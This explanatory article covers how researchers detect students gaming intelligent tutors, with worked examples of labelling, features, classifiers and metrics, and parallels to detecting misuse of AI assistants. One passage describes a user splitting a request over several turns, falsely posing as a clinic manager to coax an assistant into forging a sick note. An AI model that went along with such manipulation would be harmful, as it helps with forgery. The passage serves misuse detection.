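# Detecting Students Who Game Intelligent Tutors, and What It Teaches About Detecting Misuse of AI Assistants

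## What is gaming a tutor, and what is misuse of an AI assistant?

An intelligent tutor is teaching software that follows a student's work step by step, gives hints and feedback, and estimates which skills the student has mastered. Some students learn to get answers from the hints and feedback without working anything out. Researchers call this gaming the system, or gaming. Since 2004, researchers in educational data mining, the field that studies learning through the records teaching software keeps, have built gaming detectors. These are models or sets of rules that use logged behaviour to classify whether a student is gaming.

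Companies that run AI assistants, the general-purpose conversational systems built on large language models, now face a seemingly similar task. They try to work out from a conversation whether a user is manipulating the assistant into giving harmful help. The research on tutors is two decades older and includes classroom trials of software that responds when it detects possible gaming.

### One equation in a tutor

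Cognitive Tutors are a family of mathematics tutors developed at Carnegie Mellon University. When a student solves 3x + 5 = 20 in one of them, the software asks for each step, here 3x = 15 and then x = 5, and immediately marks each entry right or wrong. A student who types 3x = 25 has probably added 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it. This is a familiar misconception, so the tutor can respond with a message about that mistake. The software also accepts different routes to the answer. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (Koedinger and Aleven, 2021) explains that its hints always suggest a next step that fits the path the student has already taken.

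Students get hints by clicking a button. The first hint is conceptual, and later ones are more specific. For the first step of this equation, the first hint might be a reminder that doing the same thing to both sides keeps an equation true, the next a suggestion to get rid of the 5, and the last an instruction to type 3x = 15. The last hint, called the bottom-out hint, has a proper teaching purpose. Koedinger and Aleven describe it as a way to guarantee that a student who cannot find a step at least sees it done, as an example.

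The tutor continually updates an estimate of what the student knows. Most Cognitive Tutor research uses a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing, which tracks the probability that the student has mastered each skill. The calculation uses four probabilities: that the student already knew the skill, that they learn it at each opportunity, that they guess correctly without knowing it, and that they slip despite knowing it. Suppose the tutor puts the probability that a student can remove a constant from an equation at 0.40, with a guess rate of 0.20, a slip rate of 0.10 and a learning rate of 0.15. A correct first attempt raises the estimate to 0.75, which is 0.40 × 0.90 divided by the total chance of a correct answer, and the allowance for learning then raises it to 0.79. An error would instead lower the estimate to 0.08, and the allowance for learning would then raise it to 0.22. The tutor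 uses these estimates to choose the next problem and continues until the student has mastered every skill in the unit.

ASSISTments, a tutor built around questions from a Massachusetts state exam, works differently. It presents the whole problem first and breaks it into steps only when the student has trouble. The version that researchers studied for gaming in the 2000s drew its problems from fixed sets.

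### Two ways to game it

*Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) lists two forms of gaming in these tutors, and both are easy to do on the equation above. A student can click the hint button three times in two seconds, read "type 3x = 15", and type it. Or the student can reach the last step and enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn until the tutor accepts one. On a multiple-choice step, the equivalent is to tick every box.

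The first habit leaves a recognisable trace. LearnLab's *Help abuse*, a short reference entry from a learning-research centre, describes students who click through the intermediate hints too fast to read them and stop at the bottom-out hint. They often study that hint for some time, then follow its instructions. So students who game do read a hint, but only the one that makes the others unnecessary.

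A patient student can game the tutor and finish a lesson without learning it, although knowledge tracing should prevent this. The tutor credits a skill only when the student gets a step right on the first try, so a gamed step gets no credit and the student is given another problem on the same skill. But Baker, Corbett and colleagues point out in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* that the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, whose answers the student has already seen. They add that teachers sometimes move a slow student on to the next lesson to keep the class together.

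Gaming resembles cheating, but the same researchers distinguish the two because gaming exploits a loophole rather than breaking a rule. They compare it to coaching for the SAT, the American college-entrance test. Companies openly teach candidates to exploit the way its questions are built, and few people object, although copying a neighbour's answers would be a scandal. Similarly, a student who clicks through hints is using a button that the designers provided for students.

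Gaming a tutor usually means, roughly, trying to succeed in a learning task by exploiting properties of the software instead of thinking through the material. Most of the difficulty in applying this definition comes from its second half, because a log records clicks, entries and times, but not whether the student was thinking.

### How the behaviour got its name

Gaming is about as old as computer teaching. *Gaming the System*, Baker's retrospective on his own research, traces the first report to Tait, Hartley and Anderson in 1973, who studied instruction delivered by teletype, a typewriter-like terminal connected to a computer. According to *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), some students in that 1973 study picked the correct answer out of the feedback and moved on without taking in the rest.

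More reports of the behavior followed in the 1990s, each using a different term. In 2000 Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger described "hint abuse" and linked it to poorer learning. Some researchers privately used the word "sleazing", which came from a high-school student, but it was too rude for journals. Baker wanted a general term but could not think of a good one, and held a contest. Desney Tan, later a researcher at Microsoft, won with "gaming the system".

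Two papers introduced the term in 2004. One was the classroom study described below. The other, *Detecting Student Misuse of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, showed that a machine-learned model could detect the behaviour in logs. The common name let researchers treat clicking through hints and systematic guessing as one phenomenon, and look for it in software that had neither hint buttons nor multiple-choice boxes. Later examples include students who restart problems to exploit the way a system saves their work, and students who post irrelevant material in course forums that reward participation. Baker came to regret that the title of the classroom study classed gaming as "off-task behavior", a view he and his colleagues dropped after that paper.

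### The 2004 classroom study

Baker and colleagues observed five middle-school classrooms at two suburban schools in the north-eastern United States. Seventy students, aged about 12 to 14, took part in every phase. They watched a narrated slide presentation on scatterplots, took a pre-test, spent two class periods on a tutor unit on scatterplots, and took a post-test. Because the pre-test came after the slides, the difference between the two scores reflects the time with the tutor.

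While the students worked, two observers watched them one at a time for 20 seconds each. They followed an order fixed before the lesson, so that conspicuous behaviour would not attract their attention, and they watched from the corner of the eye while appearing to look at somebody else. They put each observation into one of six categories: working with the tutor, talking about the work, talking about something else, solitary distraction such as reading a magazine, inactivity, and gaming. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

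Students spent 3% of their time gaming the tutor and 11% in off-task conversation. Yet gaming was the only off-task behaviour whose frequency had a statistically significant correlation with post-test score (r = −0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1). This correlation was about as strong as the post-test's correlation with the pre-test (0.32) or with general academic achievement (0.36). The correlation for off-task conversation was −0.19, which could be due to chance. When the researchers held pre-test score and academic achievement constant, the correlation for gaming was still −0.34.

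The comparison between groups is more striking but rests on weaker evidence. Eight students gamed in more than 10% of their observations. They averaged 44% on the post-test, while the 53 students who were never seen gaming averaged 78%. But the eight had also started far behind, with a mean pre-test score of 8% against 49%, so low knowledge might explain both the gaming and the poor result. To test this, the researchers compared them with the 24 non-gaming students who had started equally low, and who averaged 68% on the post-test. The gap of 24 percentage points is large, but with only eight students in the gaming group, it was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

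The small number of sightings is another reason for caution. Three per cent of 563 observations is about 17, and 17 different students gamed at least once, so the observers must have caught most of them exactly once. With eight observations per student, a single sighting is 12.5% of a student's total, so very few sightings separated frequent gamers from occasional ones.

The study also could not establish that gaming causes poor learning. Baker and colleagues offered two explanations for the link. Students who game may care more about finishing than about learning in everything they do with the tutor, or they may game on the steps they find hardest and so skip the practice they most need. Boredom was a poor explanation, since the eight frequent gamers spent about as much time on other distractions (15%) as students who never gamed (14%). Designers had been trying to make gaming harder for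 everyone, for instance by adding a delay before each hint, but this risked obstructing the majority who used help sensibly. Baker and colleagues argued that a tutor should instead detect gaming as it happens and respond only to the students who do it.

### Why the figures for prevalence differ so much

In that classroom, 24% of students gamed, but only 3% of observations showed gaming. In a 2008 survey of several tutoring systems, Baker and colleagues estimated that 10–40% of students game at least some of the time. The share of individual stretches of behaviour that involve gaming is usually far lower.

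The share of students seen gaming depends heavily on how long observers watch. If every student had the same 3% chance of gaming in any 20-second window, 22% would have gamed at least once after eight windows, and 70% after 40 windows. Real students differ in how often they game, so the actual share rises more slowly than this.

Most later research counts clips instead of timed observations. A clip is a short stretch of logged actions that people or software judge as one unit. Rates per clip vary too, so a prevalence figure means little without its unit and setting. Zhang and colleagues divided the logs of ten university students using a chemistry tutor into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 of them, a third, contained gaming. Eight actions may give more room for gaming than 20 seconds, and the study was small and had students speak their thoughts aloud. Rates can differ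 even between similar classrooms. Baker, Corbett and colleagues found in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* that students in 2004 gamed 88% more often than students in the same schools had in 2003.

### Misuse of an AI assistant

Misuse of an AI assistant means using it to get help in doing harm. Some users ask for the harmful thing openly. Others have manipulative intent, which means they aim to mislead the assistant into giving harmful help it would otherwise refuse. A user may try this in one message, with a false claim about who they are. The attempt can also be multi-turn, meaning it is spread over several exchanges, and any single message need not show the aim.

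In a mild case, a man who wants an unearned day off is using an assistant that refuses to forge doctors' notes. He first asks what a medical sick note normally contains. He then says he manages a small clinic and asks for a template with a letterhead. Finally, he asks the assistant to fill in the template as a sample for new staff, giving last Tuesday's date and his own name without saying it is his. He doesn't ask for a forgery in any of the messages, and a real clinic manager could send the same three.

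Tutors present the same difficulty. A student who goes straight to the bottom-out hint may want only the answer, or may be about to study it as a worked example. Five wrong numbers in quick succession may be systematic guessing or careless arithmetic. In both settings, the detector has to infer an aim from behaviour that innocent people also show. The record doesn't include the fact that would settle the question, such as what the student was thinking or whether the clinic exists.

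A detector's positive judgement, or flag, may apply to a clip or a student in a tutor, and to a message, a conversation or a whole account in an assistant. When a detector judges each message separately, someone who sends thousands of harmless messages has thousands of chances to be flagged by mistake.

### How to measure a detector

The standard measures are easiest to understand as counts. The table below describes an imaginary detector that has judged 1,000 clips, 50 of which contain gaming. The same table would work for conversations with an assistant.

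| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not gaming | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the behaviour is present, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. People often confuse the last two. This detector flags only 10% of innocent clips, but about 70% of its flags are wrong because innocent clips far outnumber the rest.

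Raw agreement with the truth is a poor guide for the same reason. The detector is right about 895 clips, or 89.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 95% and useless. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each makes a positive judgement. It then divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. In the table, chance would produce 82.85% agreement, so kappa is (0.895 − 0.8285) ÷ (1 − 0.8285), or about 0.39. The detector that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

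Kappa also measures how well two people agree, which matters because the "truth" in such a table is normally a human judgement. Two researchers in the study by Zhang and colleagues separately labelled the same 100 clips, and their kappa for gaming was 0.86. If each saw gaming in about a third of the clips, they agreed on roughly 94. The 2004 classroom study has no such figure because its observers deliberately never watched the same student at the same time. They could only compare the overall proportions they recorded for each student in a practice lesson, which correlated at 0.79.

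Most detectors produce a score, and someone then chooses the threshold for flagging a case. The AUC, which some papers write as A′, does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Baker and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.85 for distinguishing students who gamed and learned poorly from students who did not game. A detector that ranks students this well may still be unreliable about single clips.

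The AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but risky as a guide to using one. If only 10 of the 1,000 clips contained gaming and the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Its AUC would not change, but its precision would fall from 30% to about 7%.

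## How is a gaming detector built?

To build a gaming detector, people first label samples of student behaviour as gaming or not gaming. These labels matter most, because the detector is built to reproduce them. The builders then convert the tutor's log into features, which are numbers that describe an action or a clip, and look for a model or a set of rules that reproduces the labels from those numbers. Finally, they test the result on students whose data they have kept aside.

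### Labels from the classroom

The first detectors relied on live observation. In the 2004 classroom study, Baker and colleagues recorded gaming only when they saw several rapid guesses or help requests within one 20-second observation. If a student did two different things in that time, the observer recorded only the first, so a student who chatted for five seconds and then raced through the hints would have been recorded as chatting.

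Observers in the room can notice things that a log doesn't record, such as a student asking a neighbour for the answer. But their notes are hard to use for training software. The researchers could tell from the notes how often each student was seen gaming, for example in one of eight observations, but not which clicks were part of the gaming.

Observation also yields few examples. Walonoski (2006), in *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, used it to train detectors for ASSISTments. Over eight 50-minute class periods, only 19 of 850 observations were of gaming, and they came from 8 of 145 students. A model trained on so few cases can easily pick up quirks of those eight students. Detectors for ASSISTments had modest success in those years. *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, by Paquette, Baker and colleagues, gives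 a kappa of 0.181 on new data for a detector published in 2006 and 0.370 for another published in 2013.

### Labels from printed logs

Text replays let coders label gaming from logs instead of observing students in the classroom. After the lesson, software cuts the log into clips and prints each one as readable text, and a trained coder decides whether it shows gaming. This is much faster than classroom observation, two coders can judge exactly the same behaviour, and each label applies to a specific stretch of the log.

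*Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, by Levin, Baker and colleagues, used this method on 2021 data from MATHia, as Carnegie Learning now calls its Cognitive Tutor. A clip ran until it contained at least eight actions and lasted at least 20 seconds. For each action, the coder saw the time since the start of the clip, the problem and step, what the student entered, the skill involved, the tutor's estimate of that skill, and the tutor's assessment of the entry.

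The clip below is invented, but its layout is similar. A taxi charges $4 plus $3 a mile, and the student must fill in three boxes: the cost of 2 miles ($10), the cost of 5 miles ($19), and the distance $25 buys (7 miles).

| Action | Seconds | Box | Student's action | Tutor's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Cost of 2 miles | Enters 6 | Known error: left out the $4 |
| 2 | 9 | Cost of 2 miles | Enters 10 | Correct |
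| 3 | 21 | Cost of 5 miles | Enters 8 | Wrong |
| 4 | 23 | Miles for $25 | Enters 8 | Wrong |
| 5 | 26 | Miles for $25 | Asks for help | First hint |
| 6 | 27 | Miles for $25 | Asks for help | Deeper hint |
| 7 | 28 | Miles for $25 | Asks for help | Bottom-out hint: 7 |
| 8 | 32 | Miles for $25 | Enters 7 | Correct |

Most coders would probably label this clip as gaming. The student starts sensibly but then enters the same wrong number in two boxes within two seconds and clicks through to the bottom-out hint too fast to read the hints before it.

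There is an innocent explanation too. Three goes into 25 about eight times, so the student may have forgotten the $4 again, typed 8 into the wrong box and moved it to the right one. When that failed, the student may have wanted to see the answer in order to work backwards from it. A coder cannot see the student's reasons. The clip also ends before the next problem, where the student might solve the same kind of step unaided, and it doesn't show what the rest of the class did with this box. (A later model adjusts for how often students in general appear to game on the same type of task.)

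Because the judgement is uncertain, researchers first check that two coders agree. In the study by Levin and colleagues, two coders labelled 60 clips and reached a kappa of 0.62, just above the 0.6 that researchers often treat as the minimum for behaviour this hard to define. One of them then labelled 600 more clips alone. Six could not be classified, and 31 of the other 594 (about 5%) contained gaming.

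Two experts can reach a kappa of 0.6 and still disagree about many of the rare cases. Paquette and colleagues used a set of 600 clips from the scatterplot tutor that two experts had labelled separately. One expert found 29 gaming clips and the other found 33, but they agreed on only 19 of the 43 clips that at least one of them called gaming. Their kappa was still above 0.6 because they also agreed that 552 clips contained no gaming. We should not expect a detector trained on one expert's labels to match them perfectly when a second expert does not.

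The choice of clip also affects the labels. In ASSISTments, Paquette and colleagues defined a clip as everything a student did between one original problem and the next. Clips ranged from one action to more than 50, and 73% had fewer than three, which is rarely enough to show a systematic pattern. The researchers therefore drew one sample that matched the real mix of lengths, up to 25 actions, and another limited to clips of 4 to 25 actions. The same expert found gaming in 3.5% of the first sample and 8.5% of the second.

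Building a gaming detector takes a lot of human work. The older algebra data that Levin and colleagues reused came with 18,737 labels. They point out that companies can easily refit a tutor's knowledge-tracing model because it needs only the ordinary log, whereas a gaming detector needs new human labels. Companies therefore seldom refit gaming detectors.

### Turning clicks into features

A raw log entry records that a student typed 8 into a certain box at a certain moment. This is of little use to a model without features that add context, such as whether two seconds is fast for that box and whether what came before a wrong answer makes it suspicious.

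Time is the simplest example. Suppose students average 17 seconds on the third box in the taxi problem, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Action 4 took two seconds, so it was 1.5 standard deviations faster than average. On a box that students usually fill in three seconds, two seconds would not be unusual.

No action can take less than zero seconds, so a single action on this box can't be more than 1.7 standard deviations below the norm. A run of quick actions stands out more clearly than any one of them. Levin and colleagues included features that add up the values for the previous three and the previous five actions. In the taxi clip, the values for actions 4 to 8 add up to −7.4.

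Other features count recent events. One is the number of help requests in the last eight actions, which is three at the end of the taxi clip. Another is the number of errors in the last five actions, which is three when the student first asks for a hint. A third counts how many of the last five actions were on the same step, since a student who is guessing systematically tends to stay on one step.

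Some features draw on the student's history before the clip. They include the percentage of past problems in which the student got this step wrong, the number of times the student has made an error or asked for help on the skill, and the tutor's estimate of the student's mastery. A quick error from a student with an estimated mastery of 0.95 is probably a slip, while the same error from a student at 0.10 might be a guess. The model can also use the tutor's distinction between known misconceptions and other errors. In the taxi problem, a student would get 6 by multiplying correctly but forgetting the fixed charge, which suggests at least some thought.

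Levin and colleagues calculated 17 features like these for every action. But the labels applied to whole clips, so they summarised each feature across the clip in nine ways: number of values, mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, sum, median, lower quartile and upper quartile. Each clip became a row of 17 × 9 = 153 numbers with one human label.

The detector has information about the student's past that the coder largely lacked. But it is trained only to reproduce the coder's labels, so the extra information doesn't make it better than the coder at inferring what the student was thinking.

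### The latent response model

The 2004 detector relied on classroom observations, which gave the proportion of gaming for each student but didn't label individual actions. Its builders therefore used a latent response model from psychometrics, the field of psychological measurement. The model assumes that each action has a hidden property, in this case whether it was gaming, and that only a total over many actions is visible.

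The calculation starts by giving each action a score. This is a weighted sum of features, of the form:

score = w₀ + w₁ × time + w₂ × recent help requests + w₃ × time² + w₄ × time × past errors + …

Squared terms let a feature's effect grow faster or slower than in a straight line. Products of features, called interaction terms, let one feature change the effect of another, so speed might raise the score a lot for a student with many past errors but hardly at all for one with few. The model then treats actions with a high enough score as gaming and calculates their share of the student's actions. The builders choose the weights that bring these shares as close as possible to those the observers recorded.

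Suppose two imaginary students have 200 logged actions each. Observers saw the first student gaming in one look out of eight, or 12.5%, and never saw the second student gaming. If a set of weights marks 24 of the first student's actions as gaming, the prediction is 12%, which is close. If the same weights mark 30 of the second student's actions, the prediction is 15% although the observed rate is 0%, so the weights need to change. The search for weights continues until the errors across all the students are small.

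This method can use labels that an ordinary classifier could not, but many different selections of 24 actions would give the first student the same 12%. A good fit is therefore evidence that the model identifies which students game, but much weaker evidence that it identifies when they do. The observed proportions are also rough, because they are based on about eight observations per student.

Overfitting is another danger. The version that Baker and colleagues tested across two lessons and two year groups had 26 base features. Those features, their squares and their pairs make 377 candidate terms, and the two year groups together had fewer than 200 students. With so many candidates, some will match the observations by luck. The 2004 model added terms one at a time. The later version used a filter to guide the search, based on how strongly candidates correlated with gaming and with one another.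 In both, the researchers checked each choice by fitting the model without one case and then predicting that case.

The original model treated all students who gamed as one group during training. Baker and colleagues trained the later version to find only those who gamed and learned poorly, and it was considerably better at separating them from students who gamed without apparent harm. Labeling students this way also required test results, which a classroom observer could not have supplied.

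The features most strongly related to this harmful gaming resemble the behaviour a teacher would describe. In the scatterplot lesson, they included several quick actions in a row and a high error rate on skills that used pop-up menus, where a student can try every option. In a geometry lesson, they included several very quick errors in a row and repeated help requests on skills the student had often got wrong before.

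### Thirteen rules from one expert

Ten years later, another group of researchers, Paquette and colleagues, studied how an expert coder interpreted text replays. She had labelled 10,397 clips from 59 students who used Cognitive Tutor Algebra for a full school year, and had found gaming in 708 of the clips. The researchers coded alongside her, listened to her think aloud, and interviewed her about her decisions.

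She interpreted individual actions, for instance reading a short pause before an entry as a sign of a guess, and looked for suspicious combinations of these interpretations. The researchers wrote down 19 of the interpretations, which they called constituents, and 13 patterns that combine them over two to four actions. A clip that matches any of the 13 patterns counts as gaming.

In their notation, one of the patterns is:

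`incorrect → [guess] & [same answer/diff. context] & incorrect`

The arrow separates two successive actions. The student first enters a wrong answer. The next entry must repeat that answer in a different part of the problem, be wrong there too, and follow so quickly that it looks like a guess.

Actions 3 and 4 of the taxi clip fit this pattern. The student enters 8 for the cost of 5 miles and, two seconds later, enters 8 for the distance. Both answers are wrong, so the rule marks the clip as gaming regardless of the other six actions. It would do the same if the student had typed the number into the wrong box by mistake and then moved it, because that correction fits the pattern as well as a guess does.

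In *A System-General Model for the Detection of Gaming the System Behavior*, Paquette, Baker and Moskal put the 13 patterns into a single file of code for a widely used toolkit for making tutors. The software compares sequences of five actions with the patterns, either while a student works or later, from logs. It counts repeated help requests as one action so that repeated clicks on the hint button don't fill the sequence. The three hint requests in the taxi clip would count as one, leaving six actions. The first five include the repeated 8, so the software would flag the student.

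When a rule flags a clip, a teacher can look at the log entries that triggered it and decide whether the reason is a good one. A new tutor can also use the same patterns without new training if its log records the necessary details.

At first, the rules reached a kappa of 0.330 on the quarter of the data that Paquette and colleagues had set aside while studying the expert. That was better than the 0.24 of an earlier machine-learned detector for the same tutor, but well below the 0.6 or so that two trained people reach. Such low agreement is surprising because the rules came from the expert whose labels they were meant to reproduce. The 13 patterns evidently did not capture all of her judgement, and she may not have been consistent from one clip to the next.

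### Classifiers trained on clips

Once clips have labels, a standard machine-learning program can learn how the features relate to the labels. The original detector for Cognitive Tutor Algebra was a decision tree, which sorts clips through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether the average action was more than one standard deviation faster than normal, and the next whether the student had asked for help more than twice. The questions continue until the clips in each group mostly share one label. The program picks the questions and cut-off points that best separate the labels.

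Levin and colleagues built a similar tree with current software and compared it with newer methods on the same data from 2005. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees built on different random portions of the data, had an AUC of 0.784. XGBoost, which adds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, had 0.763, and the single tree had 0.736.

Gaming is rare, which is a problem for all these methods. Only 5.5% of the older clips contained it, so a program trained to make few errors tends to miss it. Levin and colleagues therefore added synthetic gaming clips, with feature values between those of similar real ones, until half of the training clips were gaming. Their 2021 data had 31 gaming clips and 563 others, so balancing them takes about 17 synthetic clips for every real gaming clip. The synthetic clips make the program less likely to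 miss gaming, but they can't add any form of gaming that the 31 real clips did not contain.

A small invented scoring formula shows how a feature-based detector treats the taxi clip differently from a rule. It is simpler than a random forest but works on the same kind of information:

score = −4.5 − 1.2 × average time + 0.6 × help requests + 0.5 × errors − 1.0 × mastery

Suppose the first three actions took about the usual time, so that the average over the whole clip is 0.9 standard deviations faster than normal. The counts of recent help requests and recent errors both peak at three during the clip, and the tutor's estimate of mastery is 0.30. The score is −4.5 + 1.08 + 1.8 + 1.5 − 0.3 = −0.42. The usual formula for turning a score into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), gives 0.40. The detector would flag the clip at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

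Suppose the student had paused for the usual 17 seconds before entering 8 in the second box. The entry would no longer look like a guess, so the rule about repeated answers would not apply, although another of the 13 patterns might still catch the hint requests. In the feature-based formula, the average time would move from −0.9 to −0.7, and the probability would fall only from 0.40 to 0.34. The rule depends on the order and timing of two particular actions, while the formula adds up evidence from all eight actions and ignores their order.

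### Combining rules and learning

Paquette and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both. They kept the 19 constituents from the expert study but had an algorithm generate many new patterns from them, including combinations no expert had noticed. The algorithm then kept the patterns that best detected gaming, which they called pattern features. Their simpler count features recorded how many times each of 25 action types and constituents appeared in a clip.

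They fed these features to a naive Bayes classifier, which starts from the base rate of gaming and adjusts the probability for each feature. About 7% of the clips in their data were gaming. If a pattern appeared in 20% of gaming clips and 2% of the rest, finding it would multiply the odds of gaming by ten and raise the probability from 7% to about 42%. The method is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent evidence, so it counts the same evidence twice when two patterns nearly always occur together.

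| Detector | Features | Kappa | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules | 13 patterns | 0.330 | none |
| Pattern hybrid | 20 pattern features, 2 count features | 0.477 | 0.770 |
| Count hybrid | 6 count features | 0.332 | 0.875 |
| Combined hybrid | Predictions of both hybrids | 0.457 | 0.901 |

The expert's rules have no A′ because they give only a yes or no, with no degrees of confidence to rank. The pattern hybrid matches the expert's judgments of individual clips most closely, since gaming consists of actions in a certain order and patterns capture that order. But many clips contain none of the patterns and get nearly the same score, so the detector cannot rank them against each other. Counts lose the order of events but spread the clips along a scale, which improves the ranking. Combining patterns and counts lowered kappa slightly but produced the best ranking.

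By these figures, the pattern hybrid would be slightly better for software that interrupts a student in the middle of a problem, because that depends more on being right about the individual clip. A school that wants to pick out the ten students who most need a teacher's attention needs a good ranking, so the combined hybrid would suit it slightly better. All the figures measure agreement with one coder, so they include any peculiarities in her judgement. Researchers can also ask a language model to label the printed clip, but they still need trustworthy human labels to compare its labels with.

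### Testing on students the detector has not met

A detector usually does better on the data it was trained on than on new data, so researchers typically test it with cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, train the detector on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test. With student data, how the data is divided matters a great deal.

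Clips from one student resemble each other because the student types at a certain speed, has certain gaps in knowledge and, if they game, probably has a favourite way of doing it. Suppose one fast typist produced 12 of the 31 gaming clips in a data set. If the researchers divide the clips at random into four parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other three, about nine of the 12 will be in the training data each time and three in the test data. The program can identify those three by the student's typing speed, without learning anything general about gaming. The detector would then do very well on the test but flag fast typists at other schools who aren't gaming. Dividing single actions at random is worse, because two consecutive clicks in one burst of guessing can be split between the training data and the test data.

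Holding out whole students closes this gap. Levin and colleagues divided the students into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth, so that no student was in both the training and test data. They pooled the predictions from all four rounds before calculating the AUC. Pooling helps when the behaviour is rare, since 31 gaming clips spread evenly over four groups would leave only about eight in each. They added synthetic clips only to the training data, after dividing the students. Adding them earlier would have mixed test students' behaviour into some of the training clips and changed the test data's base rate from its true value of about 5%.

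The precaution is built into the latent response model. The model fits one proportion per student, so leaving out one case means leaving out all of that student's actions.

Even this test is easier than real use. Baker and colleagues saw students teaching each other new ways to game, so a student in the test group may have learned a trick from a classmate in the training group. Only data from other classes can show whether a detector depends on habits that spread through one classroom. Applying the detector to a different lesson is harder still.

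## Does a flag show that the student is avoiding learning?

A student who clicks through three hints in two seconds has skipped them, and a detector will probably flag the clip. But the student may have skipped them out of laziness, to reach an example worth studying, or because they remembered that the early hints made no sense last time. Researchers have tried to separate these cases using test scores, response times, recordings of students thinking aloud, and comparisons between lessons.

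### Gaming with and without harm

Baker and colleagues called students who gamed and learned poorly "gamed-hurt" and the others who gamed "gamed-not-hurt". Their later detector, trained to find only gamed-hurt students, separated them very well from gamed-not-hurt students (A′ = 0.96) and less well from students whom nobody had seen gaming (A′ = 0.85).

The observers had therefore given one label to behaviour that took two different forms in the log. The two groups of students differ in outcome, but this does not show that the detector had found the ones who were really avoiding the work, because outcome is an unreliable guide to intent. For example, a student who already understands scatterplots can click through every hint out of laziness and lose nothing, while a student who is lost can try one answer after another in the hope of seeing a pattern and still fail the post-test.

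Prior knowledge probably accounts for part of the 0.96. In this line of research, the harmful label went to students who started with low scores and gained little. The detector's features include a student's past errors, so it could separate the groups partly by how much they knew. The name "gamed-hurt" also suggests that gaming caused the harm, which a comparison of test scores cannot establish.

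The split was much less clear in the following year's classes, where the same detector reached only 0.69. Those students gamed far more often than the previous year's students, but a smaller proportion of those who gamed learned poorly. A school that looked only at the amount of gaming would have worried more about the second year's students, even though their gaming was less often a sign of poor learning.

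### Jumping to the answer in order to study it

Some students may skip the early hints because they want a worked example. A hint like "Do the same thing to both sides" doesn't help much if you have never seen an equation solved, but the bottom-out hint shows the step done. Psychologists have found that people learn well from worked examples, especially if they explain the steps to themselves. In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) looked for signs that students were using hints this way in the logs of a geometry tutor.

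A log has no entry for thinking, so they estimated it from the gaps between actions. In their model, a student who has opened a bottom-out hint thinks about it, types the answer, and may then reflect on it before starting the next step. The log counts that reflection as time spent on the next step, so the estimate has two parts:

time spent thinking about a hint = (time from hint to answer − typing time) + (time on the next step − usual time on such a step)

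The estimate uses the student's fastest answer, about one second, as typing time. It uses the student's median time after steps solved without a bottom-out hint as the usual time on the next step. Medians reduce the effect of very long gaps, the longest of which was over 25 minutes, too long to have been spent thinking about one angle. Suppose a student typically answers nine seconds after opening the hint and then takes seven seconds on the next step, compared with five when the previous step was solved without such a hint. The estimate is (9 − 1) + (7 − 5) = 10 seconds.

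Among 18 students using the ordinary version of the tutor, this estimate had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain. Total time on the tutor had a correlation of only 0.23, which could be due to chance. Another 19 students had to name the theorem behind each correct answer, which let the researchers time reflection directly. The correlation in that group was 0.41. In both groups the estimate was almost unrelated to the pre-test, so the students who thought longer were not just those who already knew more.

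These groups are very small. With 18 students, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value between about 0.02 and 0.77. The estimate also describes a student's habit over many hints, so a tutor could not use it to decide whether to interrupt a particular click.

Shih and colleagues' measure doesn't reveal the student's aim either, and they didn't intend it to. They point out that it applies whether the student went looking for an example or meant to game. LearnLab describes help abuse as students racing to the last hint and then often studying it for some time. The race looks like gaming, but Shih and colleagues found that studying the hint for longer goes with learning. The student in the taxi clip typed "7" four seconds after the bottom-out hint appeared, which leaves about three seconds for thought. The clip would not show any reflection after that.

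### What students say while they game

The chemistry study by Zhang and colleagues gives more direct evidence of what students were thinking. Its ten participants spoke aloud as they worked on problems about converting amounts of substances, and a researcher prompted anyone who fell silent for more than five seconds. Coders labelled the 117 clips for gaming and also labelled the speech for four activities: taking in information, planning, describing an action and noticing an error.

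Students spoke an average of 105 words in the 39 gaming clips and 74 in the others. Some of that gap arose because talkative students had more of the gaming clips, but the difference was still 18% after adjusting for each student's usual talkativeness. This suggests that gaming is not simply a lapse of effort, since students should then have had less to say while doing it.

Students' speech also showed them taking in information in 46% of gaming clips and 24% of the others, and planning in 21% of gaming clips and 27% of the others. When gaming, they more often went straight from a hint or feedback message to an attempt. One student read out a hint about a molecular weight, wondered what it meant, and entered the number to see. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gaming may be a poor form of self-regulation, in which students actively manage their own work but aim to get the answer rather than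 to learn. They borrow an earlier phrase for this, "self-regulated non-learning".

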